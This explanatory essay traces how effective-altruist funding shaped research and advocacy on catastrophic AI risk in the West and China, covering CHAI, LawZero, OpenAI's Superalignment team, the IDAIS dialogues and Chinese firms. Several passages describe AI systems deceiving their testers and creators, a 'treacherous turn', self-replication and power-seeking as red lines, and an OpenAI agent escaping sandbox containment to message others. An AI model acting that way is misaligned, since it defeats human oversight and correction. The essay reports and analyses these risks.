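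Russell already had some funding, which Open Philanthropy listed as about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Open Philanthropy's own grant made up 72% of the combined total. The grant was more important than its share of the total, because Russell had already committed most of the older money or soon would. Open Philanthropy understood that he wouldn't announce a centre without substantial new funding, and it knew of nobody else likely to provide it soon.

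Open Philanthropy gave CHAI another $200,000 in 2019, and in January 2021 it awarded $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* and *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*. Good Ventures is the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who provide most of Open Philanthropy's money. Two further grants, of $705,000 and $500,000, went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that works with CHAI. Together with the earlier funding, these grants total at least $18.9 million.

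Russell also helped found the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. It brings researchers together rather than running a laboratory, so it needs far less money than CHAI.

### Musk's grants, LawZero and Hinton

The first large sum for research on AI risk predated CHAI and came mostly from outside effective altruism. In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million. The institute awarded $7 million to 37 projects that year, according to Longterm Wiki. Russell received one of the grants, and Open Philanthropy contributed about $1.2 million of the total. Musk had recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to his Twitter followers five months before his gift. He would probably have given the money even if effective altruism had not existed, though perhaps not without Bostrom's influence.

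Bengio launched LawZero, the non-profit developing his Scientist AI, in June 2025 with nearly $30 million. *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (Waters, 2025) lists Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, and Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, among the donors. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months. According to LawZero, a Gates Foundation grant in August 2025 brought the total to more than $35 million. The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* says LawZero didn't disclose the size of the grant.

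On 16 September 2026 LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, which Bengio puts at more than US$200 million. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the money will pay for a Berlin office, more researchers and a computing facility in Canada. Even if EA-linked donors gave all of the first $35 million, they would now account for at most about 15% of the money LawZero has received or been offered. If the governments pay only half the maximum, that share could be as high as about 26%. LawZero chose to be a non-profit partly to protect itself from government pressure, but doing so will be harder now that two governments are by far its largest backers.

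Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence. The report resulted from the British government's summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments pay for the report, and Britain provides the secretariat.

Hinton hasn't founded anything. In January 2026 Good Ventures gave the University of Toronto US$700,000 to support his public work on AI safety (Goldberg 2026). The grant was the first known EA-linked money for him and came almost three years after he told CBS that AI might wipe out humanity.

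| Project | Money | Share from Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute grants, 2015 | About $7 million | About a sixth |
| Russell's funding when CHAI opened, 2016 | About $7.7 million | 72% |
| LawZero before government funding, 2025 | Over $35 million | Unclear, but less than all |
| LawZero with government funding, 2026 | Up to about $235 million | At most about 15% |
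| International AI Safety Report | Government budgets | None directly |
| Hinton's public work, 2026 | $700,000 | All |

### Who does the work

CHAI's founding investigators were established academics whose careers in AI did not depend on effective altruism. Russell's partners included Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan at Berkeley, Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the sceptical AAAI panel of 2009.

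Effective altruism probably had more influence on the junior researchers. Open Philanthropy says that part of the $705,000 grant paid for machine-learning researchers whom the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative had hired, and that the $500,000 grant paid for stipends, software and computing for CHAI's interns. The 2019 supplement supported graduate students and postdocs. A student who takes such a stipend may already be worried about catastrophic risk, may become worried later, or may just need a job.

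Daniel Dewey, who investigated the $705,000 grant for Open Philanthropy, had earlier written a list of research priorities with Russell and Max Tegmark. In a small field it would be hard to find a competent grant officer who had never worked with the applicants, but Open Philanthropy's assessment of Russell was not fully independent.

LawZero began with 15 researchers and had about 30 employees by February 2026. It grew out of Mila, Bengio's institute, and many of its researchers have connections there, according to Riehl. It has also recruited through channels close to effective altruism, advertising jobs on the 80,000 Hours board and offering projects in summer 2026 through MATS, a training programme for people entering AI safety research.

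Nobody seems to have published a count of how many researchers at either place came through EA programmes, and such a count would be hard to interpret. Someone who found a job on the 80,000 Hours board might have been an effective altruist for years, or might have used the board only because it was an obvious place to look for work in AI safety.

### What reached the companies

OpenAI received money and staff from the effective altruism (EA) movement early on. Brownell reports that Open Philanthropy gave it US$30 million, and Holden Karnofsky joined its board. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever voted for the dismissal, as did Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two directors with links to EA organisations. Altman returned within five days, and all three lost their board seats.

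Sutskever was then leading the Superalignment team with Jan Leike. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. That amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's computing power quadrupled, the team's share would fall to 5% of the total.

The team's published research included an experiment that fine-tuned a strong model, GPT-4, on answers from a much weaker one, as a stand-in for people trying to supervise a machine smarter than they are. GPT-4 outperformed the weaker model but fell short of what it could do when trained on correct answers. Müller and Spielkamp note in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that OpenAI also launched grants for outside research on controlling superhuman AI.

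But the team never received the computing power OpenAI had publicly promised it. People who knew its work later said the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sutskever left in May 2024. Leike resigned within hours, and wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. OpenAI then broke up the team, less than a year after announcing it, and moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike joined Anthropic to continue the work.

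### Bengio's appeal to leave

On 8 October 2026, Bengio (2026) published an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", asking those who put safety first to leave the frontier developers.

Bengio's main reason was that safety work inside the companies wasn't slowing the race enough, since it sometimes conflicted with releasing the next model. He had briefed the UN Security Council on the year's incidents a week earlier, and Altman and Dario Amodei had given speeches very like his own. Altman told the council, "We have a choice in front of us." Bengio agreed, but wrote that the heads of the companies weren't acting as if they believed it. He rejected the argument that the United States must reach self-improving AI before China, and each company's belief that only it would use such AI morally. He thought neither country and none of the companies was ready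 to build it safely, and he didn't expect enough regulation in time.

Bengio also repeated his admission that he had long believed what suited his work, and he plainly suspected his readers of doing the same. He quoted Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic a month earlier, on the "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who took the race for granted and tried only to make their own work safe. Bengio had an interest in persuading his readers, since he told them that LawZero lacked "time, and people like you", though he wasn't asking them to join a competitor that would profit from the race.

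He conceded that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders, which is the best argument for staying. They can also speak with an insider's authority. When Coxon resigned, senior people still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, considered this the main difference from earlier resignations. In July, employees of frontier developers had signed a public statement called Pacing the Frontier. A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. Many insiders evidently don't feel free to use an insider's authority, since 267 of the signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names.

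Others defend staying by arguing that someone less careful would take their job. Whether that is true depends on the job, since a company can easily replace one engineer among hundreds but may struggle to replace a person who can tell when a model is hiding something. Bengio's side can answer that safety research sometimes speeds up the race. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety work, and it also made chatbots good enough to sell.

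METR, an independent organisation that tests AI companies' systems, is another place to go besides LawZero. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join it. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier developer to spend too little on safety, because falling behind is too damaging. If he is right, persuading a company's managers from inside won't achieve much unless their rivals change too.

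Superalignment gives some support to both sides. Its leaders had seniority, a public promise and a team, and still couldn't get the chips, which is roughly what Bengio would predict. But after they left, OpenAI didn't slow down and no longer had a team devoted to the problem.

### Did the money make the concern?

Critics point out that the same donor, Open Philanthropy, appears repeatedly. Brownell found that it had funded both the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, which organised the two main statements of 2023. It had also paid the salaries of technology fellows in the US Senate. Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the harms of automated decisions, cite a fellow who joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. The following year, Heinrich became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. They put Open Philanthropy's spending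 on AI safety research at $336 million, and they think the movement attracts outsized resources because its ideas suit Silicon Valley. Richard Sutton told Brownell that the open letters were part of a "concerted effort" to change which opinions people regard as respectable.

Donors funded Russell and Hinton after both had already come to fear catastrophic risk from AI. Russell was convinced by 2013, two years before the Future of Life Institute's grant and three before Open Philanthropy's. In explaining its grant to CHAI, Open Philanthropy wrote that Russell seemed more focused on the risks it cared about than any other mainstream academic of his seniority. The gap between Hinton's change of mind and his funding was even longer. Bengio is the exception, since he shared in a $2.4 million grant in 2017, but he went on calling runaway AI science fiction for at least another year. If the money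 helped change his mind, it did so slowly.

Open Philanthropy's funding could have influenced Bengio indirectly. He credits Russell's *Human Compatible* with preparing him to change his mind, and Russell wrote the book while Open Philanthropy was funding his centre. Open Philanthropy also discloses spending $17,000 on publicity for the book. The publicity can't have brought it to Bengio, who read it before publication, or to Judea Pearl, whose endorsement is printed in it. The grant to Russell's centre might have given him more time to write. But he had been making the central argument since 2013, and with his textbook sales and record, he wouldn't have had trouble finding a publisher.

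The dates are weaker evidence about the field as a whole, because donors can change the balance of opinion in a profession without changing anybody's mind. Suppose that 10 of 100 professors are worried about catastrophe. A donor pays each of the 10 to hire five researchers who share the worry, and nobody else hires anyone. The worried share of the field rises from 10% to 40%, or 60 people out of 150. The critics would be right that money had made worry look much more common, even though all 10 professors were worried before they received any.

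Something like this probably happened among people who work on AI safety full time, and Kyunghyun Cho's remark about junior researchers is consistent with that. It can't have happened on that scale across AI research, where the median estimate of the risk was the same in 2023 as in 2016. Much more money is also available for making AI more capable. Hinton told Goldberg that 99% of companies' investment goes into making AI smarter and 1% into safety. The figure is rough, but the imbalance is real, and a researcher motivated only by money would hardly have chosen safety.

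The critics' case is more convincing on publicity and politics. Donors paid for organisations that collected signatures and for staff who advised legislators, which made the scientists' opinion far more prominent. This could be sinister or just ordinary advocacy, since AlgorithmWatch also wants legislators to adopt its priorities.

### Who else would have paid, and when?

In 2016 Russell's one serious alternative to Open Philanthropy's grant was an application to the National Science Foundation for $7–10 million over ten years, which would have provided nearly as much per year. But competition for these awards was fierce and the decision was still months away, so Open Philanthropy didn't wait. If the application had succeeded, something like CHAI might have opened in 2017 or 2018. Otherwise Russell would have had the Leverhulme money and a few smaller grants, enough for several students but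 not for a centre.

Open Philanthropy believed that nobody else would pay. This was a funder's judgement of its own importance, though Berkeley staff reviewed the page before it was published. Russell had told GiveWell two years earlier that government agencies probably wouldn't fund the subject until it had a technical framework. There were other wealthy donors. In 2019 the Schwartz Reisman Foundation, which has no evident connection with effective altruism, endowed the Toronto institute that now houses Hinton's safety work, but the money was for research on technology and society in general.

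Governments began to spend large sums after ChatGPT. Britain held its summit in November 2023, and in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which combines money from governments, companies and philanthropists for research on controlling advanced AI. Canada and Germany have offered LawZero more than ten times what Open Philanthropy is known to have given for CHAI's work over a decade.

Their reasons have little to do with the philosophy of effective altruism. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told The Logic that safety research "cannot be an afterthought", and he defended the September grant as a way to strengthen Canada's AI capacity. Seven months before the grant, Canada and Germany had signed a declaration on AI in Munich and launched an alliance to develop advanced technology with trusted partners, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration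 and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). Funding a Turing Award winner in Montreal who needed a large computing facility suited that policy.

But EA money may have helped to bring the public money forward, since Brownell reported that most of the organisations behind the British summit had links to the movement. LawZero's first $30 million was due to run out around December 2026, and the two governments announced their offer three months before that. Without the early donors, Bengio could still have started a smaller group at Mila, and Fortune (2026) lists the Gates Foundation, which is not an EA funder, among LawZero's backers. He would have had less to show the Canadian government, though perhaps not much less, since ministers were mainly backing him personally.

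Effective altruist funding mattered most between about 2016 and 2023, when the scientists' concern was already public but few other donors would pay for full-time research on it. Without that money, the field would probably have been several years behind when ChatGPT came out, with far fewer people who had finished doctorates on the control problem.

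## Chinese scientists who warn of catastrophic risk

Effective altruism has a much smaller presence in China than in the West, yet several of China's most senior AI scientists also warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. The most eminent is Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in 2000 for his work on the theory of computation and moved from Princeton to Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2004. Most of the others also worked at leading universities or state-backed laboratories when they gave their warnings.

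| Name | Post | Early dated sign of concern |
|---|---|---|
| Huang Tiejun | Peking University; chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) | Article on a "super brain", January 2015 |
| Gao Wen | Peking University | Paper on the dangers of general AI, 2021 |
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Survey on existential risk, 2021 |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Tsinghua; former president of the search company Baidu | Signed the extinction statement, May 2023 |
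| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua | Convened a meeting on AI risk, October 2023 |
| Zhang Hongjiang | Founding chairman of BAAI | Signed that meeting's statement |
| Xue Lan | Tsinghua; a scholar of public policy | Joined Hinton's appeal for safety spending, October 2023 |
| Zhou Bowen | Director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Proposed that safety keep pace with capability, 2024 |

### What is known of their routes

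Huang's views are the easiest to follow over time. The blog post *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* summarises his 2015 article, in which he saw no fundamental obstacle to building a machine that copies the human brain. He thought such a machine could run indefinitely, cooperate with any number of others and keep improving itself. He hoped it would be less narrow-minded than people, but admitted that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen".

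In 2023 Huang signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause. He doesn't seem to have explained how he went from hoping for a super brain to wanting a pause, and he may never have given up that hope. In mid-2025 he said people should build stronger shields rather than blunt a spear for being too sharp. BAAI hasn't produced much research on such defenses.

Zhou Bowen spent more than a decade at IBM in the United States and says he has been thinking about human-level AI since 2016. His "AI-45° law" holds that AI systems should become safer at the same rate as they become more capable, following the diagonal on a graph of safety against capability. He has committed staff to this goal, and his laboratory does much of China's best work on testing AI for dangerous capabilities. A framework he helped write sorts safety methods into three layers, modelled on Judea Pearl's three levels of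 causal reasoning. One blogger found the sorting questionable and thought the framework mostly pointed to areas of research.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, one of the founders of AI in China, became worried because of flaws in the technology itself. In a 2022 speech he said that researchers had expected to lose control of robots only when machines approached human intelligence, but had already lost it while they were still rudimentary. He meant that nobody could explain or reliably steer neural networks. His examples were biased algorithms and faked videos, and he dismissed the idea that people would use AI to make weapons. His case therefore shows that concern about control can arise from research alone, but not that it leads to fear of catastrophe. He is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security.

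None of the other six seems to have published an account of how they changed their minds, as Bengio did in an essay and Hinton did in interviews. Their papers and signatures show when they were willing to warn people, but not when they began to worry or who prompted it. Several had long careers at American universities or companies, so they could have picked up the argument from Western colleagues at almost any time.

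Their public statements also need to be read with some care, because prominent people in China avoid contradicting the party and sometimes repeat what officials want said. The blog post's author thinks they have considerable freedom on questions where the leadership hasn't settled its view. Some may also want to be counted among the world's farsighted scientists. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) sees a similar motive in the government, which it thinks supports a national AI safety association mainly to take part in global discussions. But Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo made many of their remarks in Chinese to Chinese audiences, so those remarks were probably not meant to impress foreigners.

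### The 2021 paper

In *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), Huang and Gao set out a full argument that AGI could cause catastrophe, more than a year before ChatGPT. They were the last two of seven authors, and the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a state body, funded the project. The paper defines AGI as a single system that can handle every kind of intelligent task. It names three sources of danger: people can't see why the system does what it does, its software or hardware may fail, and people may lose control of its "autonomous consciousness".

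The first two already apply to ordinary AI. A doctor can't fully trust a diagnosis if nobody knows which facts about the patient produced it. Loss of control is the new danger, and the argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. People design the first version of an AGI and can control it well.
2. The AGI can then write its own rules for improving itself, which leads to an intelligence explosion like the one Good described.
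3. While it is weak, it poses no threat. Once it surpasses people and has a consciousness like theirs, nobody can be sure that it will go on obeying. Bostrom calls this moment the "treacherous turn".
4. Testing can't settle the matter in advance. An AGI resembles an employee who can work out a strategy for dealing with the employer, so good behaviour in early tests is no guide to later behaviour.
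5. People therefore have to give it the right motives before it becomes powerful.

The paper concludes that an AI intelligence explosion would by default lead to certain catastrophe, and that people should design a controlled explosion instead. This prediction is more definite than any that Hinton or Bengio has made.

Liu and colleagues discuss four of Bostrom's methods for choosing a machine's motives and find problems with several. The first is to write rules or goals directly, but a machine told to keep people smiling might do it by stimulating their facial muscles. The second is to try to limit the machine's ambitions. The third is to start with an agent that already has good motives and make it more intelligent, though its motives may not survive the change. The fourth is to give the machine a procedure for working out the right rules. Liu and colleagues also propose explicit limits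 on each action and a separate monitor that interrupts the machine when a sequence of actions looks wrong. The monitor might catch a harmful plan whose steps are each allowed, if it can recognise one.

The paper's argument is weakest where it ties danger to consciousness. Russell's argument about the off switch doesn't require a machine to be conscious, and the link lets critics reply that machines will never be conscious and so will never be dangerous. The paper also uses the word "consciousness" loosely, as the blog post's author points out. It describes consciousness in one passage as a goal for researchers, because it would help machines learn as people do, and in another as what makes machines uncontrollable.

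### Home-grown or translated?

Four of the paper's 23 references are to Huang's own writing, and they support its account of how AGI might arrive through hardware that imitates the brain. Most of the paper's reasons for fearing AGI came from the West. Liu and colleagues cite Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in five places and take the image of machine capability as a rising sea from a book by Max Tegmark. They mention Dario Amodei's 2016 paper on safety problems only as an example of foreign work. The treacherous turn and the four ways of choosing an AI's motives come from Bostrom, but very little in the paper depends on effective altruism.

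In early 2018 the magazine of the China Computer Federation had also printed a debate about this between Huang and Zhou Zhihua, a machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University. As Liu and colleagues summarise it, Zhou Zhihua wrote that mainstream researchers weren't pursuing AGI and, because he worried about it, advised them not to start. Huang answered that people couldn't confine themselves to narrow AI and that nothing would stop the evolution of intelligence. Huang later signed the call for a pause, though Zhou Zhihua had been the more cautious of the two in 2018 and did not sign it.

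Scholars who study science and society also raised concerns. Liu Yidong works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institute for the history of science and writes about "ruin-causing knowledge". In *科技重大风险与人类安全危机*, a paper on major technological risks, Liu (2020) argued that advanced technology was becoming harder to control and that every line of defence had serious gaps. His worry resembles Bill Joy's about what a small group could do with knowledge alone, though Liu applied it to technology in general. Wang (2020), a colleague at the same institute, applied it to AI in *人工智能风险研究*. Wang warned that ethical codes and company self-regulation would probably fail to contain the risks of human-level AI, and called for a specialised field of research on them.

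Wang complained that the subject was neglected, as did Liu and colleagues. According to the 2021 paper, Chinese academics and companies concentrated on developing AI and paid little attention to making AGI safe. A few senior people in China had arrived at the argument, much as Wiener and Good had in the West, but hardly anyone was working on the problem.

Chinese writers have since absorbed more of the Western debate. In *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (2025), for example, the Fudan philosopher Yang Qingfeng compares Bengio's Scientist AI, which he says people often consider too idealistic, with the superalignment that Sutskever's team at OpenAI pursued.

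### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Bengio and Russell convened the first of these meetings at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) dates it to 18–20 October 2023, about two weeks before the British government's summit at Bletchley Park. Four more have followed. International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* gives the statements and signatories of the first four meetings.

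| Meeting | What the participants agreed | Signatories from the list above |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Countries must coordinate research and rules to prevent unacceptable risks | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Zhang Hongjiang |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines that no AI system should cross | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Zhang Hongjiang, Huang, Xue |
| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety is a global public good; countries should prepare for emergencies | Yao, Zeng, Zhang Hongjiang, Xue |
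| Shanghai, July 2025 | Some AI systems already undermine their creators' control | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue |
| London, April 2026 | States should jointly prevent AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin |

The Beijing statement is the clearest evidence that its signatories feared loss of control. They wanted to prohibit systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The signatories also included Toby Ord, a founder of effective altruism, and a few Chinese company executives. In Venice, participants wanted to require developers to show their national authorities that a system won't cross the red lines, according to the text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. They also wanted research into how one country could check another's claims about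 safety.

Hinton travelled to Shanghai for the fourth dialogue, on 22–25 July 2025. The participants discussed evidence that AI systems deceive people, then presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that China's largest AI conference opened in the city the day after the dialogue ended, with a speech by the premier. That December, Hinton told TMTPost that China's leaders were more likely than America's to grasp the threat of a takeover because many of them were engineers. He was guessing from their education and didn't offer evidence of what they believe.

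Zhou Bowen attended the Shanghai meeting, which his laboratory co-hosted. The organisers' list of signatories includes two of his researchers but not him. Gao Wen is not on any of the first four lists.

The fifth dialogue, at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, was mainly about misuse. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin among the signatories of the dialogue's statement, which Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research published in Chinese and English. The signatories predicted that groups or individuals with minimal resources would gain some of the hacking abilities of states within a year. They asked governments and developers to agree, in law, on capability levels that would trigger testing and delay a model's release. Delay matters most for models that anyone can download, because developers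 can't recall them. Many Chinese companies release such models, so Yao and Zhang were asking for restraint at home as well as abroad. Loss of control appears only near the end of the statement, as one of the risks still to come.

### Who organised and paid for the dialogues

People and donors close to effective altruism did much of the organising. Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop the first dialogue and then founded the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, a page by the research non-profit FAR.AI. Heide had previously studied Chinese AI policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI (SCAI's *Fynn Heide* (2025)), which began inside Bostrom's institute at Oxford. FAR.AI housed the Forum at first, and FAR.AI's chief executive joined the Forum's board when the two separated (*Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025)).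 Open Philanthropy reports giving FAR.AI $625,000 in December 2022, ten months before the first meeting.

The published grants to the Forum come to about $2.1 million. Good Ventures lists two grants from Open Philanthropy that total $1,167,513, or 55% of that amount. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* records $500,000 from Jaan Tallinn in 2024. The Packard Foundation, which has no evident link to effective altruism, gave $450,000 in 2025 and 2026, according to its *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. These figures leave out whatever the co-hosts spent. In Shanghai the co-hosts included Yao's research institute, and in London they included an Oxford programme at the school that James Martin endowed.

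The dialogues mostly gathered people who were already concerned. Huang, Gao and Zeng had written about the danger by 2021. Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng signed the extinction statement in May 2023, five months before the first meeting, and Yao presumably took the risk seriously before he convened a meeting on it. The dates don't show whether Zhang Hongjiang, Xue and Zhou were concerned before the dialogues.

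Even so, the meetings probably changed the participants' views as well as how publicly they expressed them. After the Venice meeting, Zhang Ya-Qin credited the dialogues with "advancing our understanding of extreme risks", as FAR.AI reported in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). He added that many governments, including China's, had used the statements in making policy. Without the movement's money, several of these scientists would still have been worried, but they would have had fewer chances to agree on wording with Hinton and Bengio, and their views would be much harder to find in English.

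Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue also joined Hinton and Bengio's October 2023 appeal for more spending on safety, and Yao signed the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence.

### What surveys of Chinese researchers found

From May to July 2021, Zeng's team surveyed Chinese respondents about "strong AI", meaning AI at or above human level. *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023) reports 1,032 valid replies. About 68% of respondents said strong AI would pose an existential risk to humanity, and 77% said people should develop it anyway.

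Only about 300 of the respondents worked in AI, and they were less likely than the others to see an existential risk. The team had also invited 63 people with honours from BAAI or China's main computing and AI societies. Going by the published percentages, 44 of the 61 who answered saw an existential risk and 49 of 62 wanted strong AI developed, so at least 30 of the 63 must have held both opinions. Some said people wouldn't be able to restrain such machines, or the machines would compete with them for resources. But only about 5% of the honoured group expected AI to reach human level by 2030, so most who saw a risk thought it was far off, as Hinton did in 2015.

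These figures can't show how common concern was across the profession. The team spread the questionnaire partly through its own contacts on the messaging service WeChat, which probably favoured people interested in the subject. It also asked a yes-or-no question, so someone who put the risk at 1% could reasonably answer yes. The worried scientists weren't working separately either, since Zeng and Sun thank Huang for helping to plan the survey and find participants.

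International surveys reveal little about China specifically. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave higher estimates of extinction risk, but this group includes graduates from India, Japan and South Korea as well as China, and many now work in the West. Survey results on timing also conflict. Zeng and Sun concluded that Chinese respondents expected strong AI somewhat later than foreign researchers did. In 2016, AI Impacts had found the opposite pattern for Asia as a whole, with researchers from Asia expecting machines to outperform people at every task in about 30 years and those from North America in 74.

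Students at China's two leading universities were less worried. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. Many of Yao's and Huang's students would have been eligible to take part. Four-fifths of respondents agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 7.5% disagreed. Among the harms of AI, they worried most about surveillance, then misinformation, then existential risk.

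## Why such figures appear rarer inside Chinese companies

Zhang Ya-Qin was president of Baidu until 2019, but he was a professor at Tsinghua when he signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI. Most of the other senior Chinese scientists who have warned of catastrophe also work for universities or state-backed laboratories. In *The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, Parekh (2026) collected the essays on AI risk that leaders of American AI companies have written since 2024, and found that, broadly, their Chinese counterparts were not writing similar ones.

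### What people at the companies have said

Tang Jie is the closest to an exception. He founded Zhipu, one of China's leading AI developers, out of his laboratory at Tsinghua, where he is still a professor. In *巨浪已来* ("The great wave has come"), a letter to his staff dated 11 July 2026, he wrote that work on superintelligence and work on aligning it must advance together, and noted that a foreign company had held back its most advanced model because of the risks. He most wanted to stress safety among the four areas in which Zhipu would invest, and he promised resources on the scale of ten billion to understand what happens inside neural networks. If he meant yuan, that is about $1.4 billion, four times what AlgorithmWatch's writers say Open Philanthropy has spent on AI safety research.

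In the letter, Tang also planned for AI to train itself and rewrite its own code inside a secure sandbox, so that human engineers would no longer limit its progress. This kind of containment had failed at OpenAI three days before the date on the letter, when one of the company's supposedly isolated agents found a way to leave messages for the others, according to the magazine Nanfengchuang. That was the start of the break-in at Hugging Face.

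The commentator 画画 (2026), in *智谱，害怕成为下一个MiniMax*, thinks the letter was really for investors. Shares in MiniMax, a rival, had just collapsed because investors had begun to value it like an ordinary software business, and Tang wanted them to see Zhipu as something grander. That may explain why he wrote so much about superintelligence, but it explains the safety promises less well, since they cost money and bring in no customers.

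Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, had gone further in March 2024 by signing the Beijing statement on red lines, which called for a ban on systems that improve themselves without human approval. Li Hang, then head of research at TikTok's owner, ByteDance, also signed. Tang's plan doesn't necessarily cross that line, because people could approve each step, but it comes close. Zhipu was also the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the safety commitments that governments obtained from AI developers in Seoul in 2024, as Lee (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*.

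DeepSeek's people have expressed pessimism about job losses rather than catastrophic risk. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, hardly ever appears in public, but in November 2025 the company sent a senior researcher, Chen Deli, to a government-organised conference in Wuzhen. RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025) reports that he said he was pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference* quotes him as saying that AI might take over most human work within ten to twenty years, and that technology companies would then have to act as "defenders". A headline about a pessimistic DeepSeek researcher could easily mislead someone looking for Chinese counterparts to Geoffrey Hinton.

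His colleague Liu Shengyu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently. In a September 2026 blog post, translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he predicted that AI would probably write them as well as he does within a year. He kept working because other companies would build the same models if he stopped, and those models would end his career anyway. Jacob Coxon had described much the same reasoning at Anthropic a few days earlier. But Liu most feared a world in which a few companies keep the best AI for themselves. He compared leaving the most advanced AI in Anthropic's hands to letting Hitler get the atomic bomb first.

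Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, has said different things about AI's dangers. At a summit in Beijing in January 2026, he quoted a conversation with his company's chatbot to the effect that giving up on human-level AI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear mustn't halt progress (ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*). In an interview clip that Sina Finance carried on 29 November, he called AI an amplifier of civilisation. Asked whether it could also destroy civilisation, he said one couldn't say there was no risk, which few Western sceptics would dispute.

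There is less evidence of such figures at the remaining companies. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told a conference in September 2025 that superintelligence able to improve itself was the ultimate goal. Robin Li of Baidu said in Paris in May 2024 that he feared AI improving too slowly. Yan Junjie of MiniMax argued in a speech at China's main AI conference in 2025 that no single company would monopolise the technology. Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Nobody seems to have systematically reviewed the Chinese interviews, podcasts and social media posts of senior staff at all eight companies, so other remarks may well exist.

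Part of the apparent gap is therefore due to language. Tang, Liu and Yang all made their remarks in Chinese, so anyone who reads only English might have missed them or learned of them late. But the gap is also partly real, because none of these people has put a number on the risk of extinction, resigned over it or called for development to slow down, while people at American companies have done all three.

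### Comparing like with like

Bengio and Russell were professors when they gave their warnings, and Hinton did not speak at length until he was leaving Google. Employees of Zhipu or Tencent don't have the same freedom to speak, so they are a poor comparison. Zhang Ya-Qin is a better match for Hinton because he also warned of extinction only after leaving a large company.

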